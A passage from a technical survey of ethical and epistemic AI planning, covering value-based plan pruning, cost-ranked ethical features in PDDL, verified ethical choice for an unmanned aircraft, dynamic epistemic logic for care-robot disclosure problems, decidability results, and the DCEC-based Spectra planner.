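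In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) built such a planner in the logic programming language Prolog. The agent has a numerical standard for each value, and each fact has a score on each value. A fact is acceptable if none of its scores falls below the agent's standard, so a high score on one value can't make up for a low score on another. For example, an agent with a low standard for taste will accept weak coffee that an agent with a higher standard would reject.

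In the worked example, the agent's standards are 2 for value P and 1 for value Q. Fact $p_1$ is unacceptable because it scores only 1 on P, while $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ meet both standards. The agent starts with $p_1$ and $p_2$ true and wants $p_4$.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | $p_1$, $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_1$ |
| O2 | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | |
| O3 | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | |
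| O3′ | $p_3$ | $p_1$, $p_4$ | |

The planner excludes O3′ because it would make $p_1$ true. This leaves two plans, (O1, O3) and (O2, O3). The second never removes $p_1$, so the agent reaches its goal in a state it finds unacceptable. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule blocks new bad facts but lets existing ones persist. They offer a stricter rule, under which an action that requires a bad fact must also remove it, but O2 satisfies this rule too because it doesn't involve $p_1$.

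The published code also requires each step to make at least one fact true that was false before. The planner therefore can't use an action that only makes facts false, such as switching off an alarm.

Every plan that pruning excludes contains an action with an unacceptable effect, but the excluded plans are not necessarily worse than those that remain. The rule also applies to each action separately, so a ban on waking patients would hold even if the room were filling with smoke. Wyner and colleagues leave open when an agent's values could justify a banned action and how the agent should choose among the remaining plans.

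### Turning ethical features into costs

If breaking a rule carries a penalty, the planner can compare plans as it searches. *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (Jedwabny, 2022) presents *PDDL-Ethical*, which extends PDDL with ethical rules and features. A feature is a morally good or bad characteristic, such as dishonesty, and a rule states when it applies. According to the earlier paper *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, such rules can capture several ethical theories and combine their strengths. The same paper also shows how to compile the rules into soft goals, which work like the preferences in PDDL3.

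*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) demonstrates the whole process. A language model drafts the rules, and the user corrects them and gives each feature a significance from 1 to 5. A program uses Jedwabny's method to translate the resulting PDDL-Ethical code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, then passes it to Fast Downward, a widely used planner. The user then sees the new plan next to one the same planner produced without the rules.

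The levels can become costs in more than one way. If the planner used the levels themselves, two breaches at level 3 would cost 6 and outweigh one at level 5. Large enough costs give a strict ranking, as they did for the blood robot. If at most $m$ features can apply at each level, a suitable cost for level $r$ is

$$w_r = (m+1)^{\,r-1}.$$

With $m = 3$, the five costs are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Three breaches at each of the four lower levels add up to 255, one less than the cost of a single breach at level 5.

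The slides for *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) describe an autonomous vehicle that must get its passengers to a hospital quickly, by either a toll highway or a slow side road. If the vehicle can't pay, it could slip through the toll, which is dishonest (level 2). Arriving late with an urgent patient is harmful (level 4).

| | Highway, toll unpaid | Side road |
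|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient | 4 | 64 |
| No urgent patient | 4 | 0 |

The vehicle takes the highway only in an emergency, because the rule about harm applies only then.

Fast Downward has no built-in notion of an ethical feature, so the program has to attach the cost to an action. One way is to add bookkeeping actions at the end of the plan:

```
(:action accept-dishonesty
  :precondition (and (finished) (dishonest))
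  :effect (and (settled) (increase (total-cost) 4)))

(:action confirm-honesty
  :precondition (and (finished) (not (dishonest)))
  :effect (settled))
```

The goal includes "settled", so every plan must end with an action that makes "settled" true. A separate action makes "finished" true, after which the vehicle can't take any ordinary actions. The program penalizes plans that lack a good feature, such as courtesy, rather than rewarding plans that have it, because standard planners don't accept negative costs.

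If travel time also counts as a cost, saving time can outweigh an ethical breach. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes and the side road 25. Without an urgent patient, the highway now costs 10 + 4 = 14 and the side road 25, so the vehicle cheats at the toll to save 15 minutes. If the designer multiplies the ethical costs by 100, the highway costs 410 and the vehicle takes the side road. The multiplier has to exceed the largest time saving a breach could bring, which the designer may not know in advance.

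If the search method guarantees a plan with the lowest total cost, this approach does cover plans the planner never generated, because none of them can have a lower cost. Fast Downward also has faster search methods without this guarantee, and these might return a plan in which the vehicle cheats even when an honest plan has a lower cost. The designer can also give the same costs to a top-k planner to get the next-best plans as well. In the hospital example, a cost of 64 for waking patients would rank the quiet plans first.

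### An aircraft that picks the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that an agent program chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the prototype, which controls a simulated unmanned aircraft.

The agent normally uses plans a programmer has written to comply with the Rules of the Air, and it treats these as ethical. If none applies, or those it has tried have failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent then compares the plans by their most serious violation and, if these are equally serious, by the number of violations at each level of seriousness.

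In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off.

| Option | Risks, with rank (4 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. However, the program printed in the paper lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the agent and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. With those numbers, the rule would send the agent straight on. This may be only a slip in the text, but reversing a few numbers changes the agent's choice.

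The proofs concern another scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder makes the same turn. The planner then produces three options: turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2); return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4); or make an emergency landing, which carries that risk as well as lesser ones (ranks 2 and 3). The agent turns left, and when that fails too, it returns to base.

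Dennis and colleagues used model checking to explore every case in which the intruder might appear or disappear and each plan might succeed or fail. They proved the same property for each of the four concerns: if the chosen plan violates that concern, every untried plan violates it or another at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

These four properties do not prove that the agent always makes the best choice. If the agent made the emergency landing after the failed left turn instead of returning to base, all four would still hold, because both options risk a collision with an aircraft. Yet the landing adds further risks. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

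The proofs also assume that the labels on the plans are correct, that the designer has foreseen every context, and that the aircraft is in only one context at a time. Nallur objects to the assumption about contexts and also argues that only one plan could apply. The second objection seems mistaken, since the agent chooses among three plans in each scenario. More fundamentally, the ranking may be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting values from the people affected isn't enough to guarantee a correct system, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

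The proofs also don't cover how the planner finds its plans. In the prototype, a hand-written list of options for each scenario stood in for the planner. The ranking was private to the agent, so even a real planner couldn't have used it to guide its search. If the list had left out "return to base", the agent would have made the emergency landing, and the model checker would still have verified all four properties.

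## How can a robot plan around what people know and believe?

Dennis and colleagues proved that their aircraft chooses well "to the best of its beliefs", but its ranking of plans ignores what anyone else believes. A robot that brings a patient her test result has to consider other people's beliefs, because it may have to inform her without informing the visitor in the next chair. Epistemic planning adds conditions on knowledge and belief to the planning language. Most of this work builds on dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as a quasi-standard because of its expressiveness.

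### Possible worlds

In Bolander's birthday example, the father doesn't know which of two post offices has the present. DEL represents this with two worlds, each an ordinary STRIPS state. In one, the present is at the first office, and in the other, it is at the second. The father knows whatever is true in every world he considers possible, so he knows that he is at home and that the present is at one of the two offices, but not which one.

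When there are several agents, each needs a separate record of what they consider possible. An epistemic model consists of a set of worlds $W$, a list of the facts true in each world, and a relation $R_i$ for each agent $i$. If $w\,R_i\,v$, then agent $i$ considers $v$ possible when the actual world is $w$. The operator $K_i$ ("agent $i$ knows that") has this definition:

$$K_i\varphi \text{ is true at } w \text{ if } \varphi \text{ is true at every } v \text{ with } w\,R_i\,v.$$

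Knowledge can't be false, so the worlds an agent considers possible must include the actual one. If agents can be mistaken, those worlds may not include the actual one, and the operator is usually written $B_i$ ("believes").

Operators can be nested. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) gives an example in which three agents watch four blocks through cameras. The blocks are in three columns, and one is hidden beneath another in the left column. The agent with the overhead camera sees only the top blocks, so it thinks the hidden block could be in any column. The agent on the left can see the hidden block. The agent on the right can see only that the block isn't in the right column. If the block were in the middle column, the agent on the left couldn't see it either, so the agent on the right doesn't know whether the agent on the left knows where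 the block is.

### Three ways to deliver a diagnosis

Suppose a care robot knows that a patient's test is positive. Neither the patient nor her visitor knows the result. The robot's goal is that the patient knows it and the visitor doesn't:

$$K_P\,\mathit{positive} \wedge \neg(K_V\,\mathit{positive} \vee K_V\neg\mathit{positive}).$$

The second half requires that the visitor not know *whether* the test is positive. The simpler condition $\neg K_V\,\mathit{positive}$ wouldn't protect a patient with a negative result. If the robot read that result aloud, the visitor would not know that the test was positive, since it wasn't, so the robot would have met the condition even though it had revealed the result.

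DEL represents an action by an event model, which lists the events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition and a postcondition, like a STRIPS action, and each agent has a relation showing which events they consider possible. An operation called product update combines the current worlds with the events. It pairs every world $w$ with every event $e$ whose precondition is true there, and applies the postcondition to the facts. The new relation is

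$$(w,e)\,R_i\,(v,f) \text{ if } w\,R_i\,v \text{ and } e\,R_i\,f.$$

An agent therefore considers a new world possible only if they considered both the old world and the event possible.

The robot could announce the result aloud. This action has a single event, with the precondition "positive", and everyone observes it. The negative world doesn't satisfy the precondition, so it disappears, and both people then know the result.

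The robot could instead send a private message to the patient's phone. Modeling this takes two events, "message", which has the precondition that the result is positive, and "nothing", which has no precondition. The patient can tell them apart, but when the message arrives, the visitor believes nothing has happened. This leaves three possible pairs of result and event: positive with message, positive with nothing, and negative with nothing. The patient knows the result because she considers only the first pair possible, while the visitor considers only the other two possible and so doesn't know whether the result is positive or negative.

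A third option is to hand the patient a sealed letter in front of the visitor. The two events are "positive letter" and "negative letter", each with the matching precondition. The patient reads the letter and can tell the two events apart, but the visitor can't.

In the diagram below, an asterisk marks the actual world, and a line joins worlds that the named people can't tell apart. The arrow means that the visitor thinks only the worlds in braces are possible.

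```
Before:           [positive]* --- patient, visitor --- [negative]

Announcement:     [positive]*

Private message:  [positive, message]*
                       |
                    visitor
                       v
                  { [positive] --- patient, visitor --- [negative] }

Sealed letter:    [positive, letter]* --- visitor --- [negative, letter]
```

| Plan | Patient knows the result? | Visitor knows the result? | Visitor has a false belief? |
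|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | yes | yes | no |
| Private message | yes | no | yes |
| Sealed letter | yes | no | no |

The message and the letter both achieve the goal. But after the message, the visitor considers two worlds possible, and the patient is still waiting for her result in both. He now falsely believes that she is waiting, so a robot that also values not misleading people should use the letter.

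The letter keeps the patient's result private only if the robot would also have brought one for a negative result. If the robot brings letters only to patients who test positive, and the visitor knows this, "negative letter" doesn't belong in the event model. He then learns as much from seeing the letter as he would from hearing the announcement. To keep positive results private, the robot also has to deliver letters to patients who test negative, even if they could have managed without one.

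### A secret that must never get out

Goals in DEL planning, as in STRIPS, describe only the final state. This is enough for the diagnosis because nobody in the model forgets. After a product update, agents still rule out every world that comes from one they had already ruled out. If the visitor learns the result at any step and the result doesn't change, he still knows it at the end.

Facts that change are different. Suppose the patient is infectious until she finishes a course of antibiotics. If the robot tells the visitor and then completes the treatment, she is no longer infectious in the final state, so the visitor can't know that she is. The plan satisfies the goal $\neg K_V\,\mathit{infectious}$ even though the robot has revealed the secret. The temporal rule

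$$\mathsf{G}\neg K_V\,\mathit{infectious}$$

excludes this plan. A planner can enforce it like any other "always" rule, by checking it in each epistemic state it generates. The visitor could still learn after the cure that the patient used to be infectious. To prevent this, the designer can add a permanent fact, "has been infectious", and require that the visitor not know it. Because this fact never changes back, checking the final state is enough once the patient has been infectious.

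Informed consent depends on order in a way that no goal about the final state can capture, because a patient who learns the risks after her operation ends up knowing them too. Using "weak until" ($\mathsf{W}$), the rule that she may not consent before she knows the risk is

$$\neg\mathit{consented}\;\mathsf{W}\;K_P\,\mathit{risk}.$$

A second rule of the same form can forbid operating before she consents.

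The definition of knowledge makes this rule too easy to satisfy. If a statement is true in every world an agent considers possible, everything that follows from it is too, so the model treats people as perfect reasoners. This is a cautious assumption for privacy, because the model assumes the visitor draws every possible inference. It is not cautious enough for consent, because a robot could recite the drug's chemistry and the patient would count as knowing every risk that follows from it.

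A rule against deceiving people is harder to define. Deception in the ordinary sense requires an intention to mislead, and event models don't represent intentions. A designer could instead forbid any action that leaves someone with a false belief, but that would also stop a robot from moving a sleeping patient's glasses, because she would wake up believing they were still on the table.

False beliefs also cause a technical problem. Suppose that after receiving the private message, the patient says aloud that she knows her test is positive. The precondition of this announcement is that she knows it. She doesn't know it in either of the worlds the visitor considers possible, so the update deletes both. The model counts a statement as believed if it is true in every world he considers possible. Since no worlds are left, he now believes every statement, including that the test is positive and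 that it is negative. If a consent rule used belief instead of knowledge, a planner could satisfy it without ever mentioning the risk, by misleading the patient about something else and then contradicting her. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* examines how agents should revise beliefs and reports that researchers understand the updating of incomplete knowledge well.

### Acting on knowledge

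A robot must also base its choices on what it knows itself. The father could visit both post offices, go home and wrap the present, which takes six steps. If he finds the present at the first office, though, he can skip the second and finish in four. A fixed sequence of actions can't express this, so Bolander uses policies, which choose each action according to the current state. A policy must satisfy two conditions:

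- The agent always knows that the next action is possible.
- The agent makes the same choice in any two situations that he can't tell apart.

Without the second condition, the policy could be "if the present is at the first office, go there; otherwise, go to the second". That would work in every case, but the father couldn't follow it. He can, however, find out where to go by phoning the first office and asking. A STRIPS planner would have no reason to include the call, because it moves nothing in the physical world.

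Where the action takes place also affects what others learn. Bolander describes a version of "wrap" that only people in the same location notice. With this version, the father has to wrap the present at the post office if his daughter is at home. A planner can work this out by itself, but only if the event model specifies who notices what. Bolander considers designing such models far from trivial. With the sealed letter, for instance, adding or removing one possible event determines whether the secret gets out.

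### Ethical choice in the situation calculus

In *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021) apply reasoning about knowledge directly to ethical choice, in scenarios with self-driving cars and social robots. The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is a history of actions, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Two situations with different histories are therefore different even if all the same facts hold in both (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*).

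Pagnucco and colleagues represent knowledge with an approach by Scherl and Levesque, in which a relation links each situation to those the agent considers possible. Some actions only gather information. When a car checks whether a road is empty, it rules out every situation in which its sensor would have given a different reading. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) adds that an agent in this framework also learns from ordinary actions, since it then knows they have happened.

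In the driving scenario, a car can't stop in time to avoid a pedestrian in front of it. It can continue straight, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car doesn't know this. It can also look left first. Suppose looking takes no time and the car considers only two possibilities, that the side road is empty or that two people are on it.

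| Plan | Deaths if the side road is empty | Deaths if two people are on it |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve without looking | 0 | 2 |
| Look, then choose | 0 | 1 |

Looking first is at least as good as either alternative in both cases. If the car couldn't look, neither remaining plan would be better in both cases, and the choice would depend on how the designer treats uncertainty. A rule that counts only the deaths the car knows a plan will cause would make it swerve, because going straight on has one known death and swerving has none. Swerving would kill two people if the side road isn't empty. A rule that considers the worst case would send the car straight on, but it wouldn't require the car to look when it can, because going straight on and looking first have the same worst case. The designer needs a case-by-case comparison, or some other tiebreaker, to make the car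 look.

Such rules combine a plan's possible outcomes into one judgement. Limarga and colleagues later offered several functions for scoring a plan in a given situation and related them to strategies in game theory, according to *Computational Machine Ethics* by Zhong, Song and colleagues.

Pagnucco and colleagues formalize consequentialism, which judges actions by their known or expected consequences, in two ways. The first considers only the final outcome and requires a plan to achieve the goal, be possible to carry out, and be morally no worse than the alternatives. The second considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. They also formalize deontology, under which the agent must follow the duties it knows it has. They combine the two approaches by ranking dutiful actions above good consequences. They implement their work in answer set programming, in which a designer writes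 logical rules and a solver finds every combination of facts that satisfies them.

Basing duties on knowledge avoids blaming a robot for failing to help someone it could not have known about. But it has the same weakness as counting only known deaths. A care robot that never checks on a patient never knows that it has a duty to help her, so the designer has to add a duty to check.

Limarga and colleagues give five principles for selecting plans, without using a knowledge operator. In their example, a fire breaks out on the top floor of an office building. Employees will be injured unless a robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows until someone puts out the fire. Their harm-avoidance principle resembles Lindner and colleagues' Asimovian one, so if injuries and damage both count as harms, it permits no plan, because the robot can't avoid both. If the robot didn't know whether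 anyone was inside, the principle would permit putting out the fire first only in worlds where the building is empty, because there that plan avoids both harms.

### Why a planner may search forever

Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that plan existence in DEL is undecidable in general. Unlike in classical planning, even one fact can give infinitely many states. Suppose the robot sends the patient her result in a message that might get lost, and she sends back a confirmation that might also get lost. If her confirmation arrives, the robot knows that she knows. If the robot then confirms receipt and its message arrives, she knows that the robot knows that she knows, and so on. Each new confirmation leads to a different epistemic state.

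Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, shows how such states can store a computation. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle with tiles that each have one string of digits on top and another below. The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same string along the top and the bottom. Take these two tiles:

| | Tile X | Tile Y |
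|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 11 |
| Bottom | 01 | 1 |

The row X, Y gives 011 on both lines, so this puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

Achilleos turns any such puzzle into a planning problem with two chains of worlds, one for each line of the row. In the first stage, each action adds a tile by lengthening both chains. One action then ends this stage, and from then on the planner can only remove the last digit of both chains, and only if those digits match. The goal is to empty both chains. For the row X, Y, the planner does this by removing 1, then 1, then 0. A plan exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

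The result holds even though Achilleos's actions don't change any facts and their preconditions never nest one knowledge operator inside another. Decidability depends largely on whether preconditions contain any knowledge operators.

| Restriction | Is there a plan? |
|---|---|
| Two or more agents; preconditions with unnested knowledge operators; no changes to facts | undecidable |
| One agent, who always knows what they don't know | decidable |
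| Preconditions about facts only | decidable |
| Preconditions about facts only; no changes to facts | PSPACE-complete |
| As in the previous row, with only certain actions such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |

For the third row, Bolander reports an upper bound on time that depends on how deeply the goal nests operators. At depth $n$, the time grows at most as a tower of $n+1$ exponentials. The diagnosis goal has depth 1, so its bound is doubly exponential.

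To see why the third row is decidable, suppose every precondition is about facts alone. Whether a formula of depth $n$ is true after an action then depends only on which formulas of depth $n$ or less were true before it. With finitely many facts and agents, only finitely many such formulas differ in meaning. A planner can treat two epistemic states as the same if the same formulas of depth $n$ or less are true in both, which leaves finitely many states to search.

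It therefore matters where a designer puts an ethical rule. If "the patient knows the risk" is a precondition of operating, the problem falls outside this decidable class. If the designer instead writes the rule as a temporal condition on the trace, the actions stay simple and the decidability argument still holds, because the planner only has to track the rule's automaton as well. Some preconditions can't be moved this way. When the father phones the post office, the answer he hears depends on what the employee knows, so the event model has to include a condition on her knowledge.

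*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) restricts the logic of knowledge instead of the actions. *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (2026) seeks decidability within the situation calculus.

Some planning problems are easy to solve even though the general problem is undecidable. The robot with the test result needs only one action, and a planner that tries short plans first will find it immediately. But when no acceptable plan exists, the planner may keep looking for a discreet way to tell the patient, so the designer has to decide how long the patient should wait before the robot gives up or asks a nurse.

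### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

Christian Muise and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how deeply beliefs can nest and compiling them into classical planning. Their encoding, which *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* restates, takes the viewpoint of one agent and gives each belief its own fact. "The visitor believes that the patient believes that the test is positive" becomes a single item that the planner can switch on or off. The private message might then look like this in PDDL:

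```
(:action message-patient
  :precondition (robot-believes-positive)
  :effect (and (patient-believes-positive)
               (not (patient-believes-negative))
               (when (visitor-reading-along)
                 (and (visitor-believes-positive)
                      (visitor-believes-patient-believes-positive)))))
```

The designer states the main effect and the conditions under which others notice the action. The compiler adds the effects that keep everyone's beliefs consistent, such as deleting the patient's belief that the test is negative.

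With a fixed depth, the number of statements is finite, so planning is decidable again, but the number grows quickly with depth. Ten facts and their negations make 20 basic statements. With three agents, each further level multiplies the number by six, because each agent may believe or not believe a statement. That gives 120 statements at depth 1, 720 at depth 2 and 4,320 at depth 3.

The methods from earlier sections work here without modification, which is an advantage for ethical planning. The PDDL3 constraint "always (not (visitor-believes-positive))" keeps the secret throughout the plan, and a ranked value base can include it like any other value.

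The basic encoding can't represent beliefs that contain "or". It can record that the father doesn't believe the present is at the first office and doesn't believe it is at the second, but not that he believes it is at one of them. So if he doesn't find it at the first office, the encoding gives no way to infer that he now believes it is at the second. In the sealed letter example, the encoding can't represent the visitor's belief that the patient either knows the test is positive or knows it is negative, which is the belief that makes the letter more honest than the private message.

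### Languages and planners since 2025

Epistemic planning has lacked the shared language and test problems that PDDL brought to classical planning. According to Burigana and Fabiano, most epistemic planners handle different fragments of DEL, and each has its own language for describing problems or none at all, which makes the planners hard to compare. Their language, EPDDL, resembles PDDL but covers all of DEL, and it lets users declare which fragment a problem needs. EPDDL is the official language of the International Planning Competition's first epistemic track, scheduled for a conference in Dublin in June and July 2026.

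Other work tries to make the search faster or the beliefs more realistic. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) guides the search with graph neural networks, which suit the task because an epistemic state is a graph of worlds and links. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) addresses a limitation of earlier planners that infer people's beliefs from what those people have seen, which is that they treat people as expecting anything out of sight to stay as it was. If a nurse saw a drip bag half full an hour ago, such a planner would represent her as believing it is still half full, and the robot might interrupt her to tell her something she could have worked out herself.

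In Hu and colleagues' model, agents use past observations to predict how a quantity changes. On Grapevine, a standard benchmark for planning with nested beliefs, a planner using the model could reason about what agents believe others believe about changing values, which earlier planners could not do. Hu and colleagues also prove that beliefs in the model satisfy a standard set of axioms, one of which rules out contradictory beliefs, such as the visitor's belief that the test was both positive and negative.

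## Can one planner reason about beliefs, intentions and duties together?

An epistemic planner can plan how to keep a patient's test result from her visitor, but its language has no operators for intentions or duties. Some ethical principles need both. Double effect, for example, depends partly on whether the agent intends the harm. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute therefore combined belief, intention and duty in one logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), and built a theorem prover for it called ShadowProver. *Spectra* (Rozek and Bringsjord, 2024) describes a planner that works with this prover. The planner can in principle use all of DCEC, but the paper's worked examples include no intentions or duties.

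### A logic of minds and duties

DCEC extends the event calculus, the logic of events and their effects that Berreby and colleagues also used. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list these operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{P}(a,t,\varphi)$ | agent $a$ perceives at time $t$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ knows that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ believes that $\varphi$ |
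| $\mathbf{D}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ desires that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ intends that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{S}(a,b,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ tells $b$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{C}(t,\varphi)$ | everyone knows $\varphi$, knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
| $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\varphi,\chi)$ | if $\varphi$ holds, $a$ ought to bring about $\chi$ |

Every operator includes a time. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) point out in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the agent's beliefs and intentions when it acted are what matter. The formulas can also contain the quantifiers "every" and "some". Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, in which nobody in a room believes that the room is empty.

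Unlike DEL, DCEC has no possible worlds. Its operators get their meaning from rules of inference, and a program finds out what an agent knows by looking for a proof. Suppose a care robot sees a patient fall. The rules then allow this proof:

1. The robot perceives that the patient has fallen (given).
2. It knows that she has fallen, because perceiving implies knowing.
3. It believes that she has fallen, because knowing implies believing.
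4. It has a duty to call a nurse if she falls, and it believes that it has this duty (given).
5. It intends to call a nurse, by a rule that turns recognised duties into intentions.

Another rule covers communication. If a nurse tells the robot something, the robot believes that the nurse believes it, but what the nurse said may still be false.

DCEC gives up possible worlds but still assumes that people reason perfectly. Its agents know everything they could prove from what they know, so a patient who is told the drug's chemistry counts as knowing every risk that follows from it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that people don't reason like this and say the rule fits organizations and other deliberate agents better.

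### How ShadowProver finds a proof

Good theorem provers already exist for first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and quantifiers. The easiest way to use one, treating "knows" as an ordinary relation like "owns", leads to contradictions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show this with a murder example. A detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic allows a prover to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, including in statements about what the detective knows. The prover would then conclude that the detective does know Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Writing out all the rules of DCEC in first-order logic avoids the error but makes the search very slow.

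ShadowProver instead replaces each statement about a mental state or duty with a single symbol before it calls a first-order prover. "The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes $p$, and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" becomes $q$. The first-order prover can't substitute Moe's name because $p$ has no parts. If the first-order prover finds no proof, ShadowProver goes back to the full statements, uses the rules of DCEC to derive new ones, and tries again.

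Suppose a robot must work quietly if the nurse believes the patient is asleep. Suppose also that the nurse knows the patient is asleep. In the first round, the first-order prover has "if $p$, then quiet" and $q$, where $p$ stands for the nurse's belief and $q$ for her knowledge. Nothing links $q$ to $p$, so the proof fails. ShadowProver then derives the nurse's belief from her knowledge, which adds $p$, and the second round succeeds.

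Govindarajulu and colleagues left for future work the proofs that their method never proves anything false and never misses a proof. They also had no similar system to compare it with. An example in *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), in which a guest called Robert draws conclusions at a dinner party, suggests how much the extra operators slow the prover down. The prover took about 0.1 milliseconds to find the first-order proofs about his drink, and about 0.9 seconds to find those about nested beliefs, such as Robert's belief that his host believes that Robert believes the host is wealthy.

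### Planning with a prover

Spectra's actions look like those of STRIPS, with preconditions, additions and deletions, but a state is now a set of formulas. The planner repeats these steps:

1. It takes the unexplored set of formulas that is cheapest to reach and asks the prover whether the goal follows from it. If so, it saves the plan.
2. For each general action, such as "an agent moves to the right-hand room", it asks the prover which agents and objects make the preconditions provable.
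3. For each answer, it removes the action's deletions from the set and adds its additions. It saves the new set for later unless it has already visited it.

It stops when it has as many plans as the user requested or has nothing left to explore.

Rozek and Bringsjord demonstrate this on a small version of the Grapevine benchmark. Agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ start in the left-hand room of two. The goal is that $b$ believes $a$'s secret, that $c$ doesn't, and that $a$ believes $b$ believes it. In the shorter of Spectra's two plans, $c$ leaves the room and then $a$ shares the secret.

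| Stage | What the formulas include | Does the goal follow? | Next action, and why it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all three are on the left; $b$ and $c$ don't believe the secret | no | $c$ moves right, because $c$ is on the left |
| After the move | $c$ is on the right | no | $a$ shares the secret, because $b$ is in the same room and $c$ isn't |
| After sharing | $b$ believes the secret; $a$ believes that $b$ does; $c$ still doesn't | yes | |

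In the other plan, $a$ and $b$ move right and leave $c$ behind.

These proofs are little more than lookups. A second example requires reasoning by cases. An agent has two possible combinations for a safe and knows only that one of them is correct. Trying a combination adds the formula "if this combination is correct, the safe is open". After the agent has tried both, the prover can show that the safe is open, although nobody knows which combination worked. The father with two post offices is in a similar position, and the compiled encoding of beliefs couldn't represent his "one or the other" belief.

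This freedom creates a danger that STRIPS doesn't have. When $a$ shares the secret, the action must add "$b$ believes the secret" and delete "$b$ does not believe the secret". If the designer forgets the deletion, the two formulas contradict each other, and in many logics everything follows from a contradiction. The prover could then give formally valid proofs that any action is possible and any goal achieved. Spectra doesn't check for contradictions, because no algorithm can do so for every logic. It also deletes formulas only by their exact wording, so deleting "A and B" leaves "B and A" in place.

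An action that reverses an unknown fact causes another contradiction. Suppose a button locks an unlocked locker and unlocks a locked one, and the agent doesn't know whether the locker is locked. Adding both "if locked, then not locked" and "if not locked, then locked" to the same set makes it inconsistent. Rozek and Bringsjord suggest putting times into the formulas and using a logic in which new beliefs can replace old ones. Their other examples use a fragment of DCEC that ignores time and has no operators for desire, intention or obligation.

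### Size and speed

Rozek and Bringsjord do not report running times or a maximum problem size. RAIR Lab's code page for *Spectra* lists poor scaling to large domains as a drawback of ordinary planners, which often write out every concrete action before searching. Spectra instead uses the prover to find applicable actions during the search. If there are infinitely many, the user has to limit how many the prover returns.

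However, Spectra's search has no guidance toward the goal. It uses A\* with an estimate of zero for the remaining distance, so it first explores every action sequence with a lower total weight than the solution. If ten actions are available at each step and each leads to a new state, there are a million six-step sequences. At a tenth of a second per check, testing them all against the goal would take more than a day.

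Peveler and colleagues report a timing for a much smaller problem, using an earlier version of Spectra in a smart room where two people arrange three blocks. One person leaves, and the other changes the goal. When the first returns and starts working towards the old goal, the room shows him both goals and a plan for each. This took about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays and several calls to the planner and the prover.

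The room follows the rule that if it believes something a person inside doesn't, it tells them. In the hospital, the same rule would make a robot tell the visitor the patient's diagnosis. To prevent this, the robot would need a duty of confidentiality, but Peveler and colleagues didn't use DCEC's operator for duties.

An earlier project page, *Spectra* by naveensundarg (Govindarajulu's username), suggests speeding up planning by replacing some of the reasoning with special-purpose code, which is fast but bypasses the prover, or by writing plan templates. A template for nesting three cups, for example, is to take the smallest out of the largest, put it in the middle one, and put the middle one in the largest. The planner fills in the template and checks that the plan works before returning it, so a bad template can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan.

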